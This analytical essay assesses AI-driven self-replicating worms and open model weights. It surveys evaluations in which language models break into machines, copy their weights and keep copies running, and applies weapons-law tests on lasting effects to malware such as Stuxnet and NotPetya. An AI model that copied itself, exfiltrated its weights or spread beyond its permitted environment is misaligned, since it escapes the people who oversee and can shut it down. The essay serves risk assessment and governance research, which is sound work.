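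The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025, spread through npm, a public collection of JavaScript software packages. It stole the credentials of programmers who installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of those programmers' own packages. It followed a fixed script and needed no language model to choose its attacks. It spread quickly because many programmers install updates automatically, but it relied on npm, which could remove the infected packages and cancel the stolen credentials. Worms can spread quickly without AI, so an assessor should count only what AI adds, such as the ability to get into machines that have no weakness in common.

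### Tests of self-copying

Evaluators have also tested whether AI models can copy themselves, which is one part of what a worm has to do. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* discusses an early experiment at Fudan University, in which two open-weight models with 70 and 72 billion parameters made running copies of themselves on a separate file system in 50% and 90% of trials. Copying themselves this way is much easier than breaking into a stranger's computer. The article also notes gaps in the statistics.

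RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, separately measures whether AI models can obtain money and computing power, copy weights out of a protected system, install them elsewhere and keep the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries at each task. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

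Palisade Research found that by 2026, leading models' success rate at breaking into a machine and copying themselves to it had risen from 6% to 81% in a year, according to *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows* (Basckeira, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81%, but it is a closed model whose weights an attacker would have to steal first. Qwen, a smaller open model, reached 33% on a single graphics processor. The 33% is more relevant to assessing a release of weights, because an attacker would already have the weights.

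The website Live in the Future reports that one of Palisade's runs moved between machines four times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 40 minutes a move. The Toronto worm took days to infect a comparable number of machines per copy. A single successful chain shows how short the interval between infections can be, but it can't be used to estimate R, the average number of machines each copy infects. None of these evaluations included owners trying to remove the copies.

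The size of the weights also limits which models can spread. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks a model as powerful as Claude Mythos cannot feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too much computing power. Near-term estimates therefore concern smaller models, which fit on more machines but fail more often.

### Cheap devices that nobody cleans

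In October 2026, Anthropic published research on whether small models could spread through devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps of spreading but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The much larger GLM-5.2 completed the sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic estimated that small models would complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

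Hardware is less of an obstacle when several weak devices can run a model together. TechRadar reports that the researchers connected 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, to run a model with about 25 billion parameters. The model ran slowly, and a worm that needed all 15 boxes would stop working if any one of them was switched off. If each box is on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available at once only 46% of the time. The worm would need spare boxes or some way of working without the missing ones.

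ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that an AI worm would probably take days to copy itself. The researchers based their estimate of its spread on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. They called the estimate rough because it relied on one kind of device and one botnet.

Slow copying would limit an outbreak much more in a company than on neglected devices. Suppose that each infected device makes one copy every five days. If the owner cleans it within two days, R is at most 0.4 and the outbreak dies out. If it is a TV box that stays infected for a year, R starts at 73 and falls only as the worm runs out of targets. The owner has little reason to act as long as the television works, and the manufacturer may never issue an update. Large downloads of model weights would be visible on the network, but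 only to someone monitoring it.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the risks of open ones. Varun Chandrasekaran, who teaches computer engineering at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the findings matched other recent work but that nobody had independently verified them. He considers people who use AI to improve their hacking a bigger threat today than AI that spreads on its own. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* also describes broad autonomous spread as not imminent, although Anthropic's researchers advise preparing for a world in which such programs are "here to stay".

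### Has anyone found one in the wild?

As of mid-October 2026, no AI-driven worm had been publicly confirmed to have spread outside a laboratory, and the press was still describing such worms as months away. Guan and colleagues ran their worm only on its test network. The attack tool that Symantec captured in the summer resembled such a worm in some respects, but it is not known to copy itself.

The absence of a known case is better evidence against a large outbreak than against a small one. A fast worm that left traces as obvious as the Toronto prototype's would probably attract attention within weeks. A slow one that hid on a few thousand TV boxes might not, and investigators who found it could mistake it for an ordinary botnet unless they noticed the AI model. Mike Wilkes, the head of security at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that some attacker has presumably already started building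 such tools, though he was inferring this rather than reporting a known case.

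## The tests weapons law sets for effects that last

Conficker went on infecting computers for years after its makers had abandoned it. A landmine poses the same problem in a simpler form, since it can still explode after the war has moved elsewhere. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reports that the two sides in the American Civil War laid fewer than 20,000 mines, and that people found live ones in the South a century later. States have since negotiated several treaties on such weapons, and an assessor can draw on them for questions about anything whose effects outlast its use.

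Each treaty binds only the states that have accepted it. Some of the same rules are also customary law, which generally binds even states that have not accepted the treaty. Customary law develops from what states consistently do and regard as obligatory.

### Effects that an attacker cannot limit

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, mainly regulates wars between states. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not aim it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that nobody can aim at one, or uses a weapon "the effects of which cannot be limited" as the protocol requires. The last condition covers a weapon that hits its target accurately and then causes harm the attacker cannot control.

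The article does not mention time, so a long-lasting effect breaks this rule only if it would reach civilians indiscriminately. A mine that stays live for years behind a guarded fence might pass, while one left on a village path might fail even if it stayed live for only a week.

Time matters more under Article 51(5), which prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". The text sets no date after which harm stops counting. Suppose, for illustration, that a minefield holds up an enemy for one month but injures 0.1 civilians a month for 20 years, starting on the day soldiers lay it. A commander who counts only the first month expects 0.1 injuries, while one who counts all 20 years expects 24. People can disagree about how much of this harm a commander could have foreseen, but the choice of period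 may decide whether the minefield looks proportionate.

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. According to *Rule 12* in the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law, the definition of indiscriminate attacks applies as custom in both international and civil wars. The same entry records that France voted against Article 51 of the Protocol at the conference that drafted it.

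Article 36 requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins while the state can still change the design or drop the project. The article doesn't prescribe a method or require the state to use an outside reviewer or publish the result. It applies only to states, so a company that designs a weapon has no obligation under it. Watts notes that the US armed services carry out similar reviews under their own regulations.

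### How long counts as long

Article 35(3) of Additional Protocol I prohibits methods of warfare that are intended, or can be expected, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The prohibition applies only if the damage meets all three conditions. Together with Article 55, it creates a general duty to protect the environment against such damage, and states may not attack the environment as a reprisal.

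Another 1977 treaty, the convention on environmental modification techniques (ENMOD), uses almost the same words with a very different meaning. It prohibits states from using nature as a weapon, for example by setting off an earthquake. According to the ICRC, the ban applies if a state deliberately manipulates natural processes for a hostile purpose, harms another state party, and causes effects that are widespread, long-lasting or severe, any one of which is enough.

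The negotiators of ENMOD also agreed, in understandings published by the United Nations, that "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season, and "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres. The UN disarmament office's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* notes that these definitions are in the negotiating record, not the treaty text. Additional Protocol I gives no figures. Lawyers usually read its "long-term" as decades, because some of its negotiators spoke in those terms.

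Suppose an attack ruins 400 square kilometres of farmland for one growing season. If the attacker manipulated the weather to do it, the damage would be both widespread and long-lasting under ENMOD. If the attacker used ordinary bombs, ENMOD would not apply, and one season would be far too short for Article 35(3). Twenty years is 80 times as long as a three-month season, so a rule against "lasting" effects means little unless it specifies a duration.

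Both treaties are also narrower than they may sound. Article 35(3) does not cover damage that lasts for decades but stays within a small area. The dominant view is that ENMOD covers only techniques that nobody can yet carry out, which leaves it with little practical use.

### Nuclear weapons and containment

At the UN General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice (1996) gave an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances. Such an opinion carries authority but, unlike a judgment in a dispute between states, is not binding.

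Some states cited Article 35(3) of Additional Protocol I and ENMOD to argue that environmental treaties already prohibited nuclear weapons. The court did not accept that those treaties could deprive a state of its right to defend itself. It held that states must consider environmental damage when they judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. It called Articles 35(3) and 55 "powerful constraints", but only for states that had accepted them. Watts notes that France and the United Kingdom have declared that the Protocol applies only to conventional weapons, so a state may join it without accepting that these articles limit its use of nuclear weapons.

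The court also considered what sets nuclear weapons apart, including their "powerful and prolonged radiation". Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, an account by a disarmament group, reports that the court described the weapons' destructive power as impossible to contain in time or space.

The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war. But in a passage quoted in Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), it could not decide whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. An assessor therefore cannot cite the opinion as a general ban on anything that cannot be contained. It supports the weaker claim that effects without limits in space or time count heavily against a weapon but may still leave its legal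 status open.

### Banning a class that includes agents able to spread

Some biological weapons are also hard to contain, because they multiply. A small initial dose of a contagious disease may cause an epidemic that reaches the attacker's own side. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of bacteriological weapons in war, but Watts identifies three weaknesses in the ban. The protocol did not define the weapons, it left states free to produce and store them, and many states reserved the right to stop complying if an enemy used such weapons first.

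The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, with narrow exceptions related to research. It does not directly mention their use, but the parties confirmed in 1996 that they understood the convention to ban that too. By 2015 it had 171 parties.

The convention covers all biological and toxin weapons, even though toxins cannot reproduce and some disease-causing microbes do not pass easily from person to person. The parties therefore did not have to measure how far each agent would spread or how long it would last. A threshold, such as a maximum reproduction number, would have led to disputes about every agent near it, and a state could have settled such a dispute for certain only by releasing the agent.

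A ban on a whole class of weapons can be hard to verify. Making a biological weapon takes much the same skills, materials and equipment as developing a vaccine or a medicine, so an inspector may find no clear evidence of a violation. As of 2015, the parties to the biological weapons ban had not agreed on binding measures to verify compliance.

The convention also does not show that states will ban something just because it spreads by itself. Watts suggests that states gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because these had never offered much military advantage. Biological agents act slowly and may harm the army that releases them. If that explanation is right, the inability to control biological weapons helped the ban by making them both repugnant and less useful.

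### Mines that stop working by themselves

States have written their most precise rules on duration for mines. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), or Amended Protocol II, belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty to which states have added protocols on particular weapons. It entered into force on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. Within those states it also applies to civil wars and binds every party to the conflict, including armed groups.

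The protocol defines three ways for a mine to disable itself. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the mine automatically, while a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable. A self-deactivating mine becomes inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, permanently runs out. All three are forms of self-neutralisation in a broader sense, since each is built into the mine and ends its ability to cause harm.

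Armies scatter remotely delivered anti-personnel mines from aircraft or fire them from artillery, so soldiers cannot know exactly where each one lands. The protocol's technical annex requires these mines to have a self-destruction mechanism, with self-deactivation as a back-up. It requires both because self-destruction has to work at the right moment, perhaps after weeks in mud or frost, whereas a mine that relies on a battery can't fire once the battery runs down.

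| Time after laying | Limit in the annex | Out of 10,000 activated mines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At most 10% have failed to self-destruct | Up to 1,000 |
| 120 days | At most 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine | Up to 10 |

If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable 990 of the remaining 1,000 mines, or 99% of them:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

If self-destruction fails only 2% of the time, 200 mines remain, and the back-up can fail in up to 5% of them without exceeding the overall limit. A manufacturer cannot safely calculate the combined rate by testing each mechanism separately and multiplying the results, because that assumes whatever stopped one mechanism had no effect on the other.

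Besides the ten working mines, the limits allow up to 990 others to remain in the ground, unable to work as mines but still full of explosive. A deminer who finds one of the 1,000 faces a 1% chance that it is live, and cannot safely tell by looking at it. The deminer therefore has to treat all of them as dangerous, and a farmer may leave the field alone for the same reason. The annex does much more to limit the chance of an explosion than to make the land usable again.

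A state meets the standard if it designs and builds its mines to achieve these rates. The annex does not require anyone to count the mines still working on the battlefield, and it does not cover mines that never became active. The limit is also a proportion, so the permitted number of working mines grows with the number laid. If 10 million mines are laid, 10,000 could still work after 120 days.

### Mines the time limits do not reach

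The protocol exempts hand-laid anti-personnel mines from its time limits if soldiers fence and mark the area and continuously monitor it to keep civilians out. The mines may then stay live indefinitely, but before the army leaves, it must clear them or hand the area to another state's forces that accept responsibility for them.

That control can fail in the circumstances for which an army lays mines. If an enemy attack forces the army out, Amended Protocol II excuses it from guarding and clearing the area until it regains control. The enemy's forces must then maintain the protections as far as feasible, although they may not know where the mines are.

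The rules are looser for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". States could also postpone the limits on duration for up to nine years for mines they had already made, while minimising their use. Even during the postponement, each remotely delivered anti-personnel mine had to have at least one of the two features.

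One provision deals with the danger to people who remove dead mines. Some mines carry an anti-handling device, which sets off an explosion if anyone tampers with the mine. Armies may not use a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device could keep working after the mine has stopped.

### Recording and clearing

An army that lays mines by hand must record the minefield's location against at least two reference points. It must also record the mines' type, number, fuses and lifetimes, and when it laid them. For scattered mines, it must record the estimated area, the total number and the self-destruction periods. The protocol also requires anti-personnel mines to be as easy to detect as eight grams of iron, because a map of the area does not show the exact position of every mine.

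When active fighting ends, each side must use its records to protect civilians and must give the other side and the UN the information on mines it laid in areas it no longer controls. It may withhold this information for security reasons while either army remains on the other's territory. That delay can include some of the most dangerous months for residents, when families return home.

The duty to clear mines falls mainly on the government that controls the territory, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*. The side that laid the mines must provide technical and material help, but only as far as the side in control allows. This is practical because nobody can clear land without access to it, but it also means that a country may have to clear mines an invader left behind.

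Protocol V, a later addition to the same convention, covers explosive remnants of war, such as shells and bombs that failed to explode or that armies abandoned. Its voluntary technical annex advises states to record the areas they targeted, the approximate number and type of munitions they used, and the general location of any that probably failed. The records can only be approximate because an artillery crew knows where it fired but usually not which shells failed.

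Clearing mines can take far longer than the war in which they were laid. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Croatia declared its clearance complete in March 2026, about three decades after the wars that broke up Yugoslavia. In Ukraine, mines and other explosives affected about a quarter of the territory in mid-2025, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*. Complete clearance there would cost just under $35 billion over ten years. A duty to clear mines does little for people living near them unless someone funds the work, and Yeni Şafak's *Landmines, war remnants kill or injure nearly 7,000 in 2025* (2026) reports that clearance has slowed worldwide and that donors are concentrating on fewer countries.

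### Why some states wanted a ban instead

In December 1997, 19 months after Protocol II was amended, 122 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Its parties promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, or to help anyone else do so. The ban includes mines that self-destruct. The treaty's preamble, reproduced in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, refers to hundreds of people killed or maimed every week and to severe consequences "for years after emplacement".

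The preamble does not explain why limits on duration were not enough, but the gaps in those limits suggest several reasons. The limits still allowed long-lived mines inside fenced areas and, for a time, old mines that did not meet the new standard. Even a mine that worked as designed could kill a child during its first month. Compliance is also hard to check from outside, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a stockpile whether 10% of the mines would fail to self-destruct or 15%. A ban is easier to check because any anti-personnel mine in the active stockpile of a state that has banned them is a violation.

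Watts attributes much of the ban's success to a patient campaign by non-governmental organisations that made mines notorious. He thinks the protocols add very little to what an army would already do if it scrupulously distinguished between soldiers and civilians. Supporters of limits can reply that many armies are not so scrupulous, and that a numerical limit is easier to enforce than a principle.

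One advantage of limits over bans is that states that refuse to give up a weapon may still accept rules on its use. As of 2015, China, India, Russia and the United States had not joined the mine ban. A ban that the largest military powers reject can protect fewer people than a weaker rule they follow, though the ban may make the weapon less acceptable even in countries that never join.

The same disagreement arose over cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over an area. Some fail to explode and then effectively act as landmines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on rules, so a group of states negotiated a separate ban and adopted it in 2008. The United States, Russia and China also resisted prohibition in this case.

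### What makes a weapon hard to regulate

Watts looks for traits that explain why some weapons rules succeed and others fail, and he considers a weapon's effectiveness the most important. States rarely give up a weapon that reaches enemies nothing else can reach, or that might win a war. They easily agreed to ban fragments that X-rays cannot detect, which offered no special military advantage, but left nuclear weapons subject to only the most general principles.

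He also finds that states accept limits more readily before they have widely deployed a weapon. In the 1990s they banned lasers designed to cause blindness before any army had used one in combat. Weapons that would upset the balance of power tend to be harder to regulate, as the medieval church found when it tried to ban the crossbow. Weapons tend to be easier to regulate if they are notorious or cause wounds that military doctors cannot treat by their usual methods.

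None of these traits measures how long a weapon's effects last. Persistence can make a weapon notorious, as it did for mines, but it can also help make it effective. An army can hold a border with fewer soldiers if its minefield stays live all winter than if it has to replace the mines every few months. States may therefore resist a limit on duration, even though the same persistence is why civilians need one.

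The theory has limited power to predict events. People often judge a weapon ineffective after states have stopped using it, so it is hard to tell whether uselessness led to the ban or the ban discouraged armies from finding uses. Watts warns that politics, culture, timing and even personalities may outweigh the traits of the weapon. He also allows that restrictions on a weapon's use can work even where a complete ban would not.

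### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. They were the first countries to withdraw, and they cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a Polish member of parliament, argued that almost three million Ukrainian anti-personnel mines had significantly delayed the Russian invasion of 2022. She also said that there would be mines on Polish soil in a future war anyway, and that the only question was whether some would be Poland's.

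Her claim about the three million mines is a politician's account, not a military study, but it shows that lawmakers had come to believe the mines worked. Mines had become no less harmful to civilians since 1997. Watts links effectiveness more closely than any other trait with resistance to regulation. In 2015 he thought that states which insisted on keeping anti-personnel mines were becoming more willing to accept limits. The United States has since reversed earlier limits of its own, as Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports.

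The treaty's exit rule may have encouraged early departures. A state at peace can leave six months after giving notice, but a state at war remains bound until the war ends, so a government that fears an invasion has a reason to leave before one begins. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has produced and used new mines, including types dropped by drones.

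A government can thus leave the mine ban in half a year, while the mines it then lays may take decades to clear. The ban still makes it harder to return to using mines, because members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and a country that leaves has to buy or build new ones. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million, with production possible from the end of 2026. If its army laid all of them and they met the standard in Amended Protocol II, up to 15,000 could still work after 120 days.

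States that leave the ban must still follow Amended Protocol II's rules on duration, fencing, recording and clearance if they have accepted that protocol. The Finnish army has said it would make precise maps and clear plans for demining if it had to use mines, according to Mediafax. A weaker rule can therefore serve as a fallback when a stronger one fails, if states kept the weaker rule when they adopted the stronger one.

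Lebanon moved in the other direction and joined the ban on 1 May 2026, while fighting continued on its territory. It had long been reluctant because of its security situation, but at least 15.79 square kilometres of its land were contaminated with mines. The treaty still has 162 members. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 but far fewer than the roughly 25,000 a year around 1999. The long decline suggests that the ban did some good, although clearance, the end of several wars and changes in counting may explain part of it.

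Simone Wisotzki, a peace researcher in Frankfurt, called the withdrawals a dangerous precedent that other members in extreme situations could follow. The withdrawals do not show that these states would have been more likely to comply with a limit on how long mines stay active. A state that wants to protect a border for years has little use for a mine that stops working within 120 days, and might have abandoned such a limit just as readily.

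### A checklist for lasting effects

The treaties suggest five tests, and an assessor can also apply them, with some adjustment, to a computer worm or a model's weights. A weapon can pass one test and fail another. A mine behind a guarded fence may stay active indefinitely, but its owner knows where it is and has to remove it. A scattered mine with a dying battery will be active only for a limited time, but nobody knows exactly where it lies. The results cannot simply be added up into a score, because a good record is little help if nobody can reach the site, and reliable self-destruction may matter most where nobody will ever clear what remains.

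| Test | What the assessor should ask | Main treaty source | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in space | Can the user keep the effects to the intended target? | Additional Protocol I, Article 51(4) | The weapon hits accurately, but its effects spread |
| Limit in time | After how many days or years do the effects end? | Amended Protocol II, technical annex | The rule uses a word such as "long-term" without a number |
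| Self-neutralisation | Does it stop without human help, and what happens if the mechanism fails? | Amended Protocol II, technical annex | A low failure rate still leaves many survivors if the user releases millions |
| Record | Does someone know what the user released, where and when? | Amended Protocol II, Article 9; Protocol V | The people in danger receive the record too late |
| Duty to clear | Who must remove what remains, and do they have the access and money to do it? | Amended Protocol II, Article 10; the 1997 mine ban | The duty falls on whoever controls the land, who may be the victim |

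## Applying those tests, and the ethics behind them, to malware and model weights

The government-built worms Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread far beyond their intended targets. NotPetya wrecked computers around the world, while Stuxnet damaged almost nothing except the machines its makers wanted to break. The five tests for lasting effects should give different results for the two worms.

### Two worms that escaped

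Stuxnet's makers, widely believed to be American and Israeli agencies, wanted to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant with no connection to the internet. *Limiting viral spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) describes how the attackers recruited a mole, who visited the plant several times to note how its systems were set up and then put the malware on a USB drive. For a later version, the attackers infected five contractors who worked at Natanz. The contractors had other customers, and the worm spread to more than 100,000 computers worldwide.

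Stuxnet left nearly all the computers it infected undamaged, because it interfered only with a particular kind of industrial controller connected to equipment running at 807 to 1,210 hertz, the range in which Iran ran its centrifuges at Natanz. The oil company Chevron found the worm on its systems but suffered no damage. The worm's makers also set it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

NotPetya appeared in 2017, and the United States and Britain blamed Russia for it. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, the most popular accounting program in Ukraine. The worm spread through the Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, but it also reached updated machines by using passwords it stole with a modified version of Mimikatz, a free hacking tool. It permanently disabled computers regardless of who owned them. The shipping company Maersk alone lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers.

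| Test | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in space | Spread widely but damaged only the intended equipment | Damaged computers wherever it reached them |
| Limit in time | Stopped spreading on a set date | None known |
| Self-neutralisation | Stayed inactive off target, but the copies remained | None known |
| Record | Outside analysts had to work out where it had gone | The attackers collected victims' registration numbers for their own use |
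| Duty to clear | Left to the owners | Left to the owners |

Kaminska and colleagues propose that states should design cyber operations to avoid indiscriminate damage, including damage to data, a standard that Stuxnet meets and NotPetya does not. A state would review the design before launch, because nobody directs an automated worm afterwards. Victims could check compliance by analysing the code, and careless design would breach the standard as much as intentional harm would.

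The standard is about damage, so it doesn't cover the copies that Stuxnet left behind. Kaminska and colleagues note that Stuxnet's makers could probably have deleted the copies outside Natanz but chose not to. If 100,000 owners of infected computers each spent two hours identifying and removing the worm, the attackers imposed 200,000 hours of work, or about 100 years of full-time work, on people who had nothing to do with Iran's centrifuges. The worm's expiry date stopped it from spreading but didn't remove existing copies, so the owners still had to do this work.

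### What the law says about malware that spreads

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* is the best-known statement of how the law of war applies to hacking. It gives the opinions of two groups of experts and is not legally binding. Additional Protocol I bans weapons that attackers cannot aim at a military target or whose effects they cannot limit, and the manual's Rule 105, as Kaminska and colleagues quote it, extends that ban to cyber weapons.

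Perhaps very little would break this rule. The first edition of NATO CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) treats uncontrolled spread as irrelevant if the effects are harmless or merely annoying, so malware like Stuxnet would be lawful in this respect. Malware would break the rule if it inevitably escaped from a military network and harmed civilian ones beyond the attacker's control. But a worm that cannot tell one target from another could be lawful inside a closed military network. The manual's experts struggled to think of anything that would violate the rule and kept it mainly because the technology was advancing so fast.

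Boothby (2013), in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, is more willing to find a breach. He asks whether a weapon reasonably limits its damage to the intended target, and suggests that worms and viruses that by nature spread their effects uncontrollably may fail this test.

NotPetya looks like the example the experts lacked, but it's unclear whether the rule covered it. The law of war applies to armed conflict, and as of 2021 no state had formally accused Russia of breaking international law with NotPetya. States also disagree about what counts as an attack. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Extraterritorial incidental civilian cyber harm*, Denmark, Israel and Peru count only physical damage, while France, Germany and Japan also count disabling a system. The Red Cross takes the wider view. The Tallinn manuals don't count destroying data as an attack unless it leads to physical harm,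 and NotPetya mostly destroyed data.

The Red Cross's rules for civilian hackers in wartime, which SecurityWeek lists, also forbid using malware that spreads automatically and may damage military and civilian targets alike. Because the rule is aimed at spread combined with indiscriminate damage, it would not obviously have ruled out Stuxnet.

### Proposals for responsible hacking

Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) assume in *Responsible Cyber Offense* that states will keep hacking one another, and ask how they could do less damage. They compare two spying campaigns. In the SolarWinds hack, Russian operatives gained hidden entrances to thousands of organisations' networks, then disabled almost all of them without using them. In the Microsoft Exchange hack, which the White House attributed to China, the operatives installed entrances on any vulnerable server they could find and left them open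 with easily guessed passwords, so criminals could use them too.

Adams and colleagues want worms to have clear boundaries on where they can go, a kill switch the operator can use at any time, and checks of their surroundings before they act. They write that "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm" in almost all cases.

Britain's National Cyber Force, a military and intelligence hacking unit, makes similar promises. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) commits it to accountable, precise and calibrated operations, and to predictable and controllable tools. But most of the underlying framework is secret, so the public has to take much of this on trust. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, points out that states still have no common definition of a responsible cyberattack.

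A kill switch and an expiry date fail in different ways. A kill switch needs a connection, which Conficker's makers lost when defenders took over the addresses that infected machines contacted. A worm inside a sealed network like the one at Natanz might never receive the signal. An expiry date works offline, but the makers have to choose it in advance and the infected machine's clock has to be roughly right. A careful state would build in both, for the same reason that the treaty on mines requires a back-up for self-destruction.

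### A worm that chooses its own targets

In 2021 Kaminska and colleagues considered the debate about AI in cyberattacks relatively overhyped because ordinary automation already served most attackers' purposes, which may still be true. But their proposal depends on a reviewer being able to predict a worm's behaviour from its design, and this is much harder with an AI-driven worm like the Toronto prototype. The worm writes new code for each machine it targets, and a reviewer can test a sample of the model's choices but can't list them all.

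A more capable model makes a worm safer only if the worm uses it to recognise which machines to leave alone. The Toronto worm used its model to get into machines. A state could set limits on such a worm outside the model, for example in ordinary code with a fixed list of permitted addresses and an expiry date. Instructing the model to avoid hospitals would be weaker, since the model might not recognise one. Neither method would stop someone else from capturing the worm, removing the limits and releasing it again.

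Rare failures also matter much more than they do with mines. Suppose that 10,000 copies of a worm are running when the expiry date arrives, and that the date works in 999 of every 1,000. Ten copies survive, the same number as the mine treaty would allow from 10,000 mines. Ten live mines will never become eleven. But if the worm has a reproduction number of 2 and plenty of targets left, each surviving copy has about an even chance of starting a new outbreak, and the chance that all ten die out is:

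0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

A failure rate that is tolerable for mines could therefore be useless for a worm.

The ICRC (2022) recommends that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because their effects are indiscriminate. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) describes a draft text, released by a group of states in May 2025, that would ban lethal autonomous weapons whose effects their operators cannot anticipate or control well enough to obey the law of war. Under the draft, people would remain responsible throughout. An AI-driven worm that wipes servers might not count as a lethal weapon, so the ban might not cover it, even though the reasons for the ban apply well to it.

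An AI-driven worm released on the open internet without fixed limits fails all five tests. In a closed military network, with a list of permitted addresses, it might pass the test of space and conceivably the test of time. So an assessor has to judge the worm together with its intended environment.

### Where the tests break down for open weights

Boothby defines a cyber weapon as computer equipment that someone designs, intends or uses to kill, injure or cause physical damage. Being capable of these things does not make a tool a weapon. A model like gpt-oss-120b can help with intrusions as well as ordinary tasks such as tax returns, and its developer did not design it for violence. If someone fine-tuned a copy to break the controls of a power station, that copy could count as a weapon, and so could a worm that ran on it. Releasing a model is also not usually an act of war, because the developer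 is typically a company that is not targeting an enemy and offers the file to everyone.

Open weights would fail nearly every test on the checklist. The developer cannot confine them to a place, they have no end date, they don't disable themselves, nobody has a list of the holders, and nobody can clear them. But nearly everything people publish would fail in the same way, including chemistry textbooks and free web server programs, so the checklist is no help in deciding which models to hold back.

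The tests work for weapons because almost everything a weapon does after its purpose has passed is harmful. But most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless or beneficial, and an expiry date that stopped criminals from using it would also stop hospitals.

Proportionality carries over even less well, because a company that publishes a model is not launching an attack and has no military advantage to weigh against the harm. An assessor could weigh public benefit instead, but the Cyber Law Toolkit cites guidance that commanders should disregard advantages that would appear only in the long term. Much of the good that people expect from open models is long-term, such as the results of research that nobody has begun. An assessor who applied the rule unchanged would count lasting harms but ignore these benefits, so almost any release would look wrong.

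### Harm that outlasts its reason, and people who never agreed to it

The ethics behind weapons law can still apply where the rules do not. In cases the treaties do not cover, Additional Protocol I, in a passage Boothby quotes, places people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause is about war, but the idea that an act is not permitted just because no rule covers it makes sense more widely.

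One of the oldest texts is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding bullets. Watts quotes its condemnation of weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". Once a soldier can no longer fight, injuring him further serves no military purpose. A mine that explodes after a peace treaty is wrong for the same reason. It is harder to say when the reason for publishing a model has run out, because some people may still be using it well while others use it badly. An assessor can instead ask when the continuing harm would exceed the continuing benefit and whether anyone could still act by then, though with published weights usually nobody could.

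Later texts differ on whether harm has to be deliberate. The Brussels Declaration of 1874 prohibited weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, while the English translation of the 1899 Hague rules used "of a nature to cause". Watts finds no explanation for the change. The older wording suggests that only deliberate cruelty counts, in which case the developer of an open model would not be responsible for the harm it causes. Under the newer wording, predictable effects count too. The newer wording is the better guide for releases, because hardly any developers want their models to cause harm and the dispute is about what they could have foreseen.

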